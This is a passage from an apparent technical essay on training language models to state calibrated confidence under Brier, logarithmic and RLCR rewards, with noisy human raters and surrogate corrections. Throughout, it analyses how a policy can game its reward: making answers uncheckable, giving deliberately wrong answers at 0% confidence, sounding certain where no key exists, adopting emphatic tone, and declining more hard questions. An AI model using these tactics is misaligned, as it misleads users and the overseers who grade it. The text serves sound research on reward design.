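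Surveys provide good evidence that such an option changes what people report. Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, either to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When researchers added an "I don't know" option, the distribution of responses shifted dramatically. They also looked for unstable ratings in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases, and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that a majority verdict can depend heavily on people who may not have had a settled view. It doesn't show that the remaining raters were right, and they were judging values rather than facts such as dates.

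The simplest test is to have the same rater score the same answers twice, which needs no answer key. If the rater above makes a new guess each time, about 17% of the repeated answers will get contradictory verdicts. But a rater who accepts everything they can't check will never contradict themselves, so consistent verdicts don't prove that a rater knows anything.

The "cannot tell" option can also reward the policy for making its answers uncheckable, for instance by attributing a date to an undigitised parish archive. Suppose an accepted answer scores 1, a rejected one scores 0, and "cannot tell" scores u. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the rater can check it 40% of the time, it scores 0.4p + 0.6u on average. An answer that nobody can check scores u, which is higher whenever p is below u. At u = 0.5, the policy therefore gains by obscuring every answer it estimates is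 probably wrong. Leaving "cannot tell" answers out of training can have much the same effect, because many training methods compare each answer with the average reward, and an unscored answer in effect gets that average. Setting u = 0 removes the incentive to obscure, but honest answers to hard questions then score very little.

Unscored answers can also distort calibration. Suppose the answers to which a policy assigns 65% confidence are right 80% of the time when raters can check them and 55% of the time when they can't. A policy trained only on the checkable answers will learn to label both kinds "80% likely".

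The remedy for both problems is to send a random sample of the "cannot tell" answers to an expert and weight the expert's verdicts so that they also represent the answers not sampled. The expert should also see a random sample of the answers that raters felt sure about. Otherwise the policy can avoid expert review by making raters feel sure. If an infallible expert reviewed a random fifth of all forced verdicts and corrected the mistakes, *a* would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and *b* from 0.1 to 0.08, so the gap 1 − a − b would rise from 0.40 to 0.52. Real experts would achieve less, since the twelve in *EduPanel* missed more than half of the planted errors.

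### Questions that don't require the answer

Raters who don't know when the bridge opened can still judge whether the evidence an answer cites supports its claim. Asking them to do so rewards the policy for finding sources and quoting them accurately, but also for quoting selectively. If one local history gives 1887 and another gives 1891, an answer that quotes only the first looks fully supported, and an honest "65% likely" seems overly cautious by comparison. The guidelines should therefore also ask whether the answer mentions contrary evidence, though a rater with no search tool will rarely know what it left out.

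Raters can also see that "1887" is more specific than "the late nineteenth century". If they record specificity separately from confidence, a vague range will no longer be mistaken for a careful answer. Rewarding specificity directly is riskier. In the running example, raters accept the range 12 percentage points more often than the flat date, so a bonus of more than 0.12 for naming a year would make the year score higher. A further bonus for naming the day might lead the policy to make one up. Specificity should earn points only when there is also some evidence that the claim is true.

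Telling raters to ignore tone is meant to make *a* and *b* the same for hedged and plain answers. If it works perfectly, hedging neither lowers nor raises the policy's score, so something else in the score has to reward honest confidence. Raters may also take the instruction too far and ignore "65% likely" along with the tone, or they may not follow it. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment were told to look facts up but still missed most of the faulty assertive answers. It is safer to rewrite every answer in the same plain tone before the rater sees it.

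*HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical conversations by Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, offers a way to judge the hedge itself. For the test, 262 physicians wrote grading criteria for 5,000 conversations. One group of conversations, on uncertainty, separates cases where more information from the user would reduce the doubt, cases where it wouldn't, and cases where there is no real doubt. A grader can then credit a hedge when the medicine is uncertain and mark the answer down for hedging when the medicine is clear.

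This is much better than a general preference for or against hedges, and it suits questions where experts know how much doubt is reasonable. But it measures how uncertain a physician would be, which can differ from how uncertain the model is. A model that is unsure of a well-established dose should hedge, but this kind of rubric would mark the hedge as needless. A model trained on such grades could learn which topics call for caution without learning to report its own uncertainty.

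### Seeding questions with known answers

Whatever the instructions, the designer needs to know how well each rater follows them. A common method is to seed the task with questions whose answers the designer already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse this as a contract that pays raters a basic wage, plus a bonus if their answers to the seeded questions pass a statistical test. They conclude that seeded questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary ones. In their experiments, such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks from surveys. Because raters adjust their effort to the test, the remaining loss shrinks slowly as seeded questions are added, in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n questions. Going from 100 questions to 400 would cut it by a little more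 than half.

More effort from raters helps only up to a point. In one of the paper's models, a rater judges properly with some probability and otherwise answers at random. If the rater in the running example judged properly only half the time, *a* would stay at 0.5, *b* would rise to 0.3 and the gap would shrink from 0.4 to 0.2. A bonus could restore the gap to 0.4 but could not widen it further, because a rater can't learn when the bridge opened just by trying harder.

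For the same reason, easy seeded questions measure attention but provide little information about *a* and *b*. To measure those, the designer needs questions that are hard for the rater but whose answers the designer knows for certain, such as when a bridge opened, if the date is in a record that the rater can't see. Estimates for a single rater will be rough. If a rater accepts half of 50 seeded wrong answers, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. As training goes on, the designer should also add wrong answers that experts have found in the current policy's output.

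Seeded questions can also make it worthwhile for raters to admit they don't know. Suppose 65% of the seeded answers are right and raters earn money only for correct verdicts. A rater who knows nothing can accept every answer and earn 65% of the maximum, so writing "cannot tell" has to pay more than 65% of what a correct verdict pays. If only half the seeded answers are right, it has to pay just over 50%. If it pays 70%, raters earn the most by giving a verdict only when they are at least 70% sure. A lazy rater would then write "cannot tell" every time, so the designer should include some easy questions on which it pays nothing.

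A designer can also use the same questions to test the instructions. Neither the survey research nor Ghafouri and colleagues' data show what happens when comparable raters judge the same hedged answers under different instructions. The designer can find out by randomly assigning raters to two sets of guidelines and running the matched-pair audit on both groups. Better guidelines should widen the gap in acceptance rates between right and wrong answers, not just raise acceptance of every hedged answer.

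## Scoring stated confidence when correctness is known

Designers can use questions with known answers to score the policy's stated confidence as well as to test raters. The policy gives an answer and the probability that it is right, and the designer looks up the correct answer and scores the probability against the result. Sounding sure or modest won't raise the score, because it depends on whether the bridge actually opened in 1887. We assume for now that the label is always right.

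### Why an honest number scores best

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated confidence c and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training maximises reward, so the reward is minus this gap: −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

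The policy can't change the first term once it has chosen an answer. The second term penalizes stating any confidence other than p. In the running example p is 0.65, so stating 65% gives an average loss of 0.2275 and stating 100% gives 0.35.

Raising the stated confidence c slightly brings a gain proportional to 1 − c if the answer is right and a loss proportional to c if it is wrong. At a stated confidence of 65%, the gain is 35 units and the loss is 65. If the answer has a 65% chance of being right, these cancel on average, so the expected score is highest at 65%. The linear stake in Leng and colleagues' PPO-C reward lacks this balance.

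The logarithmic score gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its average is p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), which has slope p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c). The slope is positive below c = p and negative above it, so honestly stating c = p again gives the best average score. The two scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score, and at 100% the logarithmic loss is infinite.

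Both scores also reward discrimination. In the earlier example of famous and obscure bridges, the policy earns an average Brier reward of −0.2275 by saying 65% every time, and −0.165 by saying 90% for the famous bridges and 40% for the obscure ones, though it is perfectly calibrated either way.

### Being wrong on purpose

The analysis so far takes the answer as given. A weather forecaster can't affect whether it rains, but a policy chooses its own answer and so has some control over whether it is right. Under the Brier score alone, an honest report earns −p(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right. This is below zero unless the policy is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and it can easily make sure it is wrong by giving an absurd answer. "The bridge opened in the year 3000, 0% likely" scores 0, the maximum, while an honest "1887, 65% likely" averages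 −0.2275. The logarithmic score has the same flaw, with the 1887 answer averaging about −0.65 and the year 3000 answer scoring 0.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score alone to train a model that already answered 63% of their test questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it a measured calibration error of 0.00.

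One way to preserve accuracy is to stop the score from influencing the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), by Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, trains models on a logarithmic score with its extreme values cut off. According to Damani and colleagues, that work showed that accuracy is preserved if the reward applies only to the text that discusses and states the confidence. When they tried this restriction with the Brier score, accuracy held at 62.0% and calibration error fell to 0.08, but discrimination was only 0.53, barely better than chance. The method also can't improve the answers, so it needs a model that has already learned to answer well.

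### Paying for right answers too

Damani and colleagues instead add one point for a right answer, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The policy then earns 1 − (1 − c)² if it is right and −c² if it is wrong, which averages p² − (c − p)². Stating the honest confidence, c = p, is still best and earns p² on average, or 0.4225 for the bridge. Since p² rises with p, the policy does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating how likely that is. The absurd answer still earns 0, but a real attempt with honest confidence now earns more on average.

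They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The main training set was 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two useful passages mixed with irrelevant ones. They removed one or both useful passages from two-thirds of these questions, so low confidence was often appropriate. The results below are for 1,000 test questions with both passages in place.

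| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model trained to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The second row is a weak baseline, since that policy had no training in stating confidence and gave near-certain ratings almost every time. The third row is a fairer baseline, and RLCR beats it only slightly, but without running a second large model. On mathematics problems the two had the same calibration error (0.10), and the second model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.78 against 0.67). The reward matters more than the written analysis, since requiring the policy trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to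 0.34.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same score from how readers use answers. Each reader has a threshold t and uses an answer only if its stated confidence c is at least t. A used answer scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. An ignored answer scores 2t − 1, the average score of a used answer that has probability t of being right. Averaging over readers whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. A policy that maximises this score therefore serves both cautious and adventurous readers well.

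They first tried a more direct method, putting the threshold in the prompt and rewarding the policy for declining to answer when its confidence was below it. The threshold had little effect on the policy, which declined too often even when they told it that any guess was welcome. Asking for a number and applying the thresholds afterwards worked much better. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Discrimination was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after training for correctness alone, and accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1%.

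A long answer makes many claims, and a single confidence for the whole answer gives readers little help in deciding which claims to doubt. Wu and colleagues also had the policy give a confidence for each step of a solution, but they had labels only for the final answer. They therefore scored the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the whole answer. Discrimination between right and wrong steps, as judged by GPT-5, rose from 0.62 to 0.79. Multiplying the step confidences together gave a lower figure, 0.74. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, so a wrong answer can get a suitably low total while each step keeps a fairly high confidence.

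None of these scores discourages vagueness by itself. If the answer key accepted "some time in the late nineteenth century", that answer given with 95% confidence would score 0.90, more than twice the score for "1887, 65% likely". The problem hardly arose in these experiments because the questions called for short, specific answers. Anyone using such a score has to decide in advance how precise an answer must be to count as right.

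### How much weight the confidence score can carry

A designer who cares a lot about calibration might double the Brier part, so that a right answer gets 1 − 2(1 − c)² and a wrong one gets −2c². Stating the honest confidence is still best for any given answer, but its average reward is now p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so on hard questions the policy does better by giving up and stating a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. The next table gives the best average reward under several scores. Giving up gets 0 under all of them, so it is the better choice wherever the entry is negative.

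| Score | p = 90% | p = 65% | p = 40% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.09 | −0.23 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| 1 point if right, plus the Brier score (RLCR) | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1 point if right, plus twice the Brier score | 0.72 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| 1 point if right, plus the logarithmic score | 0.57 | 0.00 | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| 1 point if right, plus 0.19 times the logarithmic score | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

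With the logarithmic score at full weight, the policy gains almost nothing by saying "1887, 65% likely". The break-even point is 64.8%.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which scores are safe. A score can be any pair of curves, one giving the reward for a right answer at each level of confidence and the other the reward for a wrong answer. It is safe if reporting the honest number earns the highest average reward, and if that reward rises with the chance of being right, so that the policy always gains by improving its answers. The paper proves that a score is safe exactly when it passes two checks.

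The first is the balance described above. At any confidence c, a small increase must raise the reward for a right answer and lower the reward for a wrong one in the ratio 1 − c to c. (Both changes may also be zero, as they are when the reward ignores confidence altogether. Then honesty costs nothing but also gains nothing.)

The second check is that a right answer must still score at least as high as a wrong one as stated confidence approaches zero. The Brier score alone fails because at 0% confidence it gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLCR gives 0 for both, so it just passes, but it would fail with any Brier weight above 1. Doubling the weight, for example, gives −1 and 0 again. Checking at zero is enough because the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers determines how fast the highest achievable average reward rises with p, the probability that the answer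 is right, and the first check ensures that this gap never shrinks as confidence rises.

The logarithmic score fails the second check at any weight, because ln c falls without limit as c approaches 0. A designer can avoid this by excluding probabilities close to 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues had the policy state a whole number from 0 to 100 and converted it to a probability between about 0.5% and 99.5%. Within that range, the logarithmic score is safe at a weight of 0.19. They also show that, apart from a possible fixed bonus for being right, every safe score is a weighted average over readers' thresholds of the kind that Wu and colleagues used. Choosing among safe scores therefore means choosing how much weight to give readers with different thresholds.

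### Giving up on the hard questions

Tan and colleagues tested whether policies exploit the unsafe scores in practice by training small open models with each score on two sets of mathematics problems, on HotpotQA, and on their own version of HotpotQA with passages missing. This table gives the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on the version with missing passages.

| Score used in training | Both useful passages present | One missing | Both missing |
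|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 1 point if right, plus 0.19 times the logarithmic score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| 1 point if right, plus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 point if right, plus the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training with the safe scores kept accuracy close to that of training for correctness alone. Doubling the Brier part made the policy lose 16% of its right answers when both passages were present and 54% when both were missing. The formula predicts that the policy will give up selectively in this way. Some of the policies ended up answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

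An unsafe score doesn't always do this much damage. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled Brier part and the full logarithmic score both reduced accuracy to practically zero, compared with 42% when only correctness was rewarded. On BigMath, another set, the doubled Brier part did almost no harm, even on the hardest third of the problems, where accuracy was about 32% and giving up should have earned more reward. The policy may not have learned to give up within 500 training steps.

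Damani and colleagues saw the same inconsistency. With the full logarithmic score, accuracy on HotpotQA was 59.5%, less than three points below RLCR. But they also built a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and had to guess the next draw. The instructions mentioned that it could answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. With the logarithmic score, the model gave that answer on nearly every question and its accuracy was zero, while with RLCR its accuracy was 34.4%. The instructions probably made this strategy easier to find, but a more capable policy might find it without a hint, so it would be unwise to rely on policies missing it.

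Calibration measures won't reveal the problem and may hide it, so accuracy on the hardest questions is the measure to watch. On the HotpotQA set with missing passages, the policy trained with the full logarithmic score had a calibration error of 0.02 and a discrimination of 0.97, compared with 0.06 and 0.75 for the RLCR policy. A designer who looked only at these scores would choose the first policy, even though it was right 9.5% of the time and the RLCR policy was right 41.7% of the time.

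Even a safe score can reward an honest attempt barely more than giving up. At p = 0.05, an honest attempt under RLCR earns 0.0025, while giving up earns 0. Tan and colleagues used another model to count how often a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 policy declined to answer when both useful passages were missing. It declined 6% of the time after training for correctness alone and 25% of the time after RLCR, close to its 27% rate before training. Its accuracy on those questions was 21.3% after training for correctness alone and 18.9% after RLCR. That is a small loss, and many users would welcome the refusals on questions like these.

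One safe score did worse, cutting the Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy on DeepMath-103K from 42.4% to 26.4%. It gives c, the stated confidence, for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 20% to 40% adds only 0.07 to the average reward under this score, compared with 0.12 under RLCR and 0.20 under the correctness reward. This weak incentive may have caused the drop, though under the same score the model's accuracy fell by no more than about two points on the other three sets.

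### Which way to err

Every safe score that rewards confidence at all makes the honest number best, but a policy will never state exactly that number, and the scores differ in how much they penalize the error. In the bridge example, stating 85% or 45% instead of 65% lowers the expected score by 0.04 under RLCR. Under the score that gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, stating 85% lowers it by 0.097 and stating 45% lowers it by 0.042. Tan and colleagues also built scores that penalize understatement more than overstatement, including one where the drops are 0.019 for 85% and 0.026 for 45%.

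These scores range from the correctness reward, at the overconfident end, to the c + ln(1 − c) score, at the cautious end. After training on BigMath, the Qwen 2.5 model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 32 points with the correctness reward, by 18 with the most lenient of the confidence scores, and by 2 with RLCR. One of the cautious scores left confidence 4 points below accuracy. On HotpotQA, however, the model was still about 11 points too confident even at the cautious end, compared with 12 for RLCR. A cautious score makes sense where a confident error does more harm than a needless doubt, but it won't remove overconfidence by itself.

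An average gap of 2 points can also hide larger ones. On the easiest third of BigMath, the RLCR policy was right 95% of the time and its average confidence was 86%. On the hardest third, it was right 31% of the time and its average confidence was 50%. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because the thirds depend on how often a different model solved each problem, which the policy couldn't see. If it can't tell a hard problem from an easy one, the best confidence it can report is somewhere between its accuracies on the two.

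### A training step that breaks the balance

The algorithm used to train a model on a confidence score can distort the confidence the model learns to state. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) reported in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, makes policies overconfident when outcomes are uncertain. GRPO samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version divides each response's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which puts all questions on a similar scale.

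Suppose the group consists of two responses, "1887, 60% likely" and "1887, 70% likely". Under RLCR they score 0.84 and 0.91 if the date is right, and −0.36 and −0.49 if it is wrong. If such dates are right 65% of the time, the 70% response scores 0.07 higher in 65% of cases and 0.13 lower in the other 35%. These differences average to zero, so training doesn't push the stated confidence up or down, as it shouldn't when the honest figure is 65%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the two differences the same size. The 70% response then scores higher more often than it scores lower, by the same amount each time, so training pushes the stated confidence towards 100%. For answers with less than an even chance of being right, training pushes it towards 0%.

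The distortion is clearest when the responses to a question are all correct or all incorrect, as happens when the policy always recalls a fact the same way. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, GRPO divides all their rewards by the same number, which preserves the balance within that question. The remedy is to leave out the division, as both Tan and colleagues and Damani and colleagues did. A designer who combines a proper score with unmodified GRPO may get an overconfident policy and wrongly blame the score.

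### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

These scores need an answer key, so their value for uncheckable questions depends on whether honest reporting carries over from checkable ones.

The nearest evidence comes from tests on unfamiliar subjects. Damani and colleagues tested the policy they had trained on HotpotQA with six other sets of questions. Its calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the policy trained only for correctness and 0.40 for the original model. Its discrimination averaged 0.68, compared with 0.50 and 0.54 respectively.

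| Test set | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 |

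The policy had learned something that carried over. Asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, it made up a name and gave it 25%. The policy trained only for correctness gave a different wrong name and 100%. (The winner was Annick Bricaud.)

But the policy's stated confidence did not adapt well to the new subjects. If nearly all the error on each set runs in one direction, as the accuracies suggest, average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy differed by 79 points between the two sets, while stated confidence differed by only about 15. Within a set, the policy often gave lower confidence to answers that were more likely to be wrong, but its confidence poorly reflected how hard the set was overall.

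Training on mathematics gave weaker results on obscure facts. Damani and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.54 and discrimination of 0.52 on SimpleQA after such training. Wu and colleagues' maths-trained model did better. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and its discrimination rose from 0.56 to 0.70, although it answered only about 6% of the questions correctly. They conclude that a model can learn calibration separately from factual knowledge. The gain in discrimination supports this, but the calibration error is less impressive, since always giving 6% confidence would have produced an error close to zero.

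Measuring calibration requires answer keys, so these experiments only show transfer from some checkable subjects to others. Questions that nobody can check are likely to differ from both, often by being more obscure or more loosely defined. SimpleQA, probably the closest of the six test sets to the bridge question, had the largest calibration error and nearly the lowest discrimination.

These experiments also differ from ordinary training in that no other reward acted on the questions outside the training set. In an ordinary run, a reward model would score the uncheckable questions at the same time, and the reward models tested so far mostly give hedged answers lower scores. A policy that can tell the two kinds of question apart could learn to give honest confidence numbers where there is an answer key and to sound certain everywhere else. Friedl and colleagues' proof allows for this, since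 good behaviour on the checkable questions can't rule it out.

Stated confidence can be partly tested without an answer key. Damani and colleagues sampled many responses to each question and added up the average confidence that the policy gave to each distinct answer. If it gives 1887 a confidence of 65% in some responses and 1891 a confidence of 60% in others, the total is 125%, and at least one of the numbers must be too high. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA. They tended to exceed 100% on unfamiliar subjects, though by less than after training for correctness alone. A designer could run this test on questions that no one can answer. But it detects only incoherence, so a policy that gave 50% to each of two wrong dates would pass.

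A more convincing experiment would divide questions by how hard they are to check instead of by subject. Researchers would train the policy with RLCR on questions that ordinary raters can settle in a few minutes, let a reward model score the rest as usual, and then test the policy on questions that only experts with the right sources can settle. None of these studies did that. The evidence better supports using stated confidence to decide which answers an expert should check first than reading "65%" on an uncheckable question as a 65% chance of being correct.

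## Scoring stated confidence when the label is often wrong

Under RLCR and the other safe scores, a policy scores best by stating its true confidence, because answers such as "1887" are checked against an answer key. On a question without a key, the designer has only the rater's verdict, and the rater in the running example accepts half of all wrong answers and rejects a tenth of right ones. A policy trained on those verdicts learns to state the probability that the rater will accept its answer.

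### Calibrated to the rater

Let q be the chance that the rater accepts an answer. By the formula from the railway example,

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

When the rater's verdict replaces the answer key, q replaces p in the average Brier reward, which becomes −q(1 − q) − (c − q)². This is highest at c = q, so the policy does best by saying "1887, 76% likely", which earns −0.182 on average, while honestly saying 65% earns −0.195. Switching to the logarithmic score wouldn't help, because any proper scoring rule elicits the probability of the event being scored, and here that event is the rater's approval.

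With this rater, q ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. The policy's stated confidence is therefore 50% when its answer is certain to be wrong (p = 0) and 90% when it is certain to be right (p = 1). The two values q and p are equal at p = a/(a + b), or about 83%. Stated confidence is too high below that point and too low above it. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves a similar result for classifiers. With enough data, training with a strictly proper loss produces probabilities that are calibrated to the noisy labels but not to the true ones. The classifier remains accurate under the kind of noise the paper studies.

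Here too, if a and b are the same for every answer, q rises with p, so the answer most likely to be true is also the one most likely to pass. That helps explain why training for correctness alone can work despite a good deal of noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write code and found average results within one percentage point of the noise-free run at noise rates up to 20%, though their confidence intervals allow larger losses. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that noise mostly slows training as long as 1 − a − b is above zero, and that false acceptances often do more damage than false rejections. Noise distorts stated confidence more easily. If a and b were both 20%, training would teach a policy with 95% confidence to state 77%, and one with 10% confidence to state 26%.

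The policy may also choose a worse answer when raters accept some wrong answers more often than others. Suppose a popular guidebook dates the bridge to 1891. The policy gives that date a 30% chance of being right, but raters who consult the guidebook accept it 95% of the time if it is right and 90% if it is wrong, or 91.5% overall. RLCR scored on verdicts gives an average reward of q², the square of the acceptance rate, which is 0.58 for "1887" and 0.84 for "1891", so the policy will answer "1891, 92% likely".

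### Building the errors into the score

A designer who knows a and b can set the rewards for acceptance and rejection so that the rater's mistakes cancel out on average. Liu, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, adapted this idea from research on training classifiers with noisy labels. Let S(c, 1) be the ordinary score for a right answer at confidence c, and S(c, 0) the score for a wrong one. The corrected score is

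if accepted: [(1 − a) S(c, 1) − b S(c, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

if rejected: [(1 − b) S(c, 0) − a S(c, 1)] / (1 − a − b)

For "1887, 65% likely", the ordinary Brier rewards are −0.1225 if the date is right and −0.4225 if it is wrong. The corrected rewards are

accepted: (0.5 × −0.1225 + 0.1 × 0.4225) / 0.4 = −0.0475

rejected: (0.9 × −0.4225 + 0.5 × 0.1225) / 0.4 = −0.7975

If the date is right, the rater accepts it 90% of the time, and the average score is 0.9 × −0.0475 + 0.1 × −0.7975 = −0.1225, exactly what an answer key would have given. If the date is wrong, the rater accepts it half the time, and the average score is −0.4225, which also matches the answer key. Overall, the rater accepts 76% of the time and the policy's average score is −0.2275, the same as it would be against the truth. Stating 76% now averages −0.2396, so the policy again scores best by stating its honest confidence.

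The same arithmetic works for any score. It should be applied to RLCR rather than to the Brier score alone, because the policy could still get a perfect Brier score by giving an absurd answer at 0% confidence. Under corrected RLCR, "1887, 65% likely" earns 1.2025 if accepted and −2.0475 if rejected, which averages 0.4225, the same as with correct labels. But the correction only recovers the score that correct labels would give, so it doesn't discourage vague answers.

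The price is noise. A single verdict now moves the reward by 3.25 points, where an answer key would move it by 1.3. Liu, Wang and Chen show that the variance of the corrected score is proportional to q(1 − q)/(1 − a − b)². In the running example, that is five times the variance under an answer key, so the designer needs about five times as many scored answers to measure an average reward equally well. If a rises to 0.7, the factor is about 16, and at a = 0.85 it is about 180. When a + b reaches 1, the formula divides by zero, because the verdicts no longer carry any information. (Beyond that point the correction works again in principle, by treating approval as evidence against an answer. In practice, a designer whose estimate fell on the wrong side of 1 would be training the policy to be wrong.)

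### When one correction has to fit every answer

All this assumes that the designer uses the right a and b for each answer. If those values are wrong, the policy's best report under the corrected Brier or RLCR reward is (q − a)/(1 − a − b), limited to the range from 0% to 100%, where q is the true chance of acceptance and a and b are the designer's values.

The imaginary rater in the matched-pair audit had a different a and b for each tone. Suppose the designer corrects every answer with the values for the plain tone. The table shows the result for an answer with p = 0.65 under corrected RLCR.

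| Tone | Chance of acceptance | Best stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76% | 65% | 0.42 |
| Hedged | 58% | 20% | 0.04 |
| Emphatic | 81% | 77% | 0.59 |

The policy learns to write "It was definitely 1887" and to state 77% confidence. The correction makes the problem worse because it divides every difference in acceptance by 0.4, including differences that come only from tone. Emphatic wording raises the policy's score by 0.17 points here, but would raise it by only 0.08 if the designer had used the raw verdicts.

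Giving each tone its own a and b would bring all three rows back to 65% and 0.42. But there is no fixed list of tones, and a policy in training will keep producing new ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that even bland phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" can get AI judges to accept wrong solutions. That strengthens the case for showing raters the claim without its stated confidence, since a rater who reads "95% likely" may be more inclined to accept it.

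Rewriting the answer won't remove differences in the rater's error rates between topics. Suppose the policy is right about 90% of 50 famous bridges and 40% of 50 obscure ones. The rater accepts 20% of wrong answers about famous bridges and 60% about obscure ones, and rejects 10% of right answers about either. Most of the policy's errors concern obscure bridges, so the pooled value of a, the share of wrong answers the rater accepts, is 54%. A correction with that value teaches the policy to state 80% confidence for famous bridges instead of 90%, and 50% for obscure ones instead of 40%. A check on average confidence would miss the problem, because the average is still 65%, the policy's overall accuracy.

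Error rates also change over time. If training raises a from 0.5 to 0.7, a correction that still uses 0.5 trains the policy to state 82.5% confidence when its confidence is 65%.

The correction fails more subtly when the policy and the rater learned from the same source. The proof that it works assumes that, given whether the answer is right, nothing else the policy knows helps predict the rater's verdict. Suppose the policy got the answer 1887 from a website that the rater also consults, and the rater accepts whatever the site says 95% of the time, true or not. The stated confidence that scores best is then 100%, however much the policy doubts the site.

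### Keeping the estimates accurate

The obvious way to estimate a and b is to use labelled questions, as in the audit, but the correction needs a lot of them. With 100 wrong answers, the estimate of a could easily fall anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the policy would learn to state a confidence between 72% (if the estimate is 0.4) and 53% (if it is 0.6). With 400, the range narrows to about 69% to 60%. Using 400 right and 400 wrong answers for each combination of three tones and ten topics would take 24,000 labels. Damani and colleagues trained RLCR on 20,000 questions, so a designer with that many labels might do better to train directly on the labelled questions. Rewriting all answers in one tone reduces the number to 8,000, though the designer will need more labels as the policy changes.

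*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) estimates the error rates without any known answers by giving each question to three raters. The designer counts how often one rater accepts, how often a given pair both accept and how often all three accept, which in the running example would be 76%, 61.4% and 51.8%. If the raters err independently and the designer knows whether the share of right answers is above or below half, only one combination of a, b and that share fits all three figures.

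They tested this method on seven sets of human judgements. On one set of questions about US capital cities, the estimates matched the true rates to two decimal places (a = 0.22 and b = 0.45). On general knowledge, the true rates were 0.45 and 0.49, a gap of only 0.06, so people's verdicts were almost worthless. The estimates were 0.31 and 0.35, a gap of 0.34. A policy trained with those estimates would always state a confidence between 41% and 59%, however strong its evidence. A likely reason for the error is that people share misconceptions, and the method counts shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. Such mistakes are especially likely on questions that raters can't check, because everyone falls back on the same impressions.

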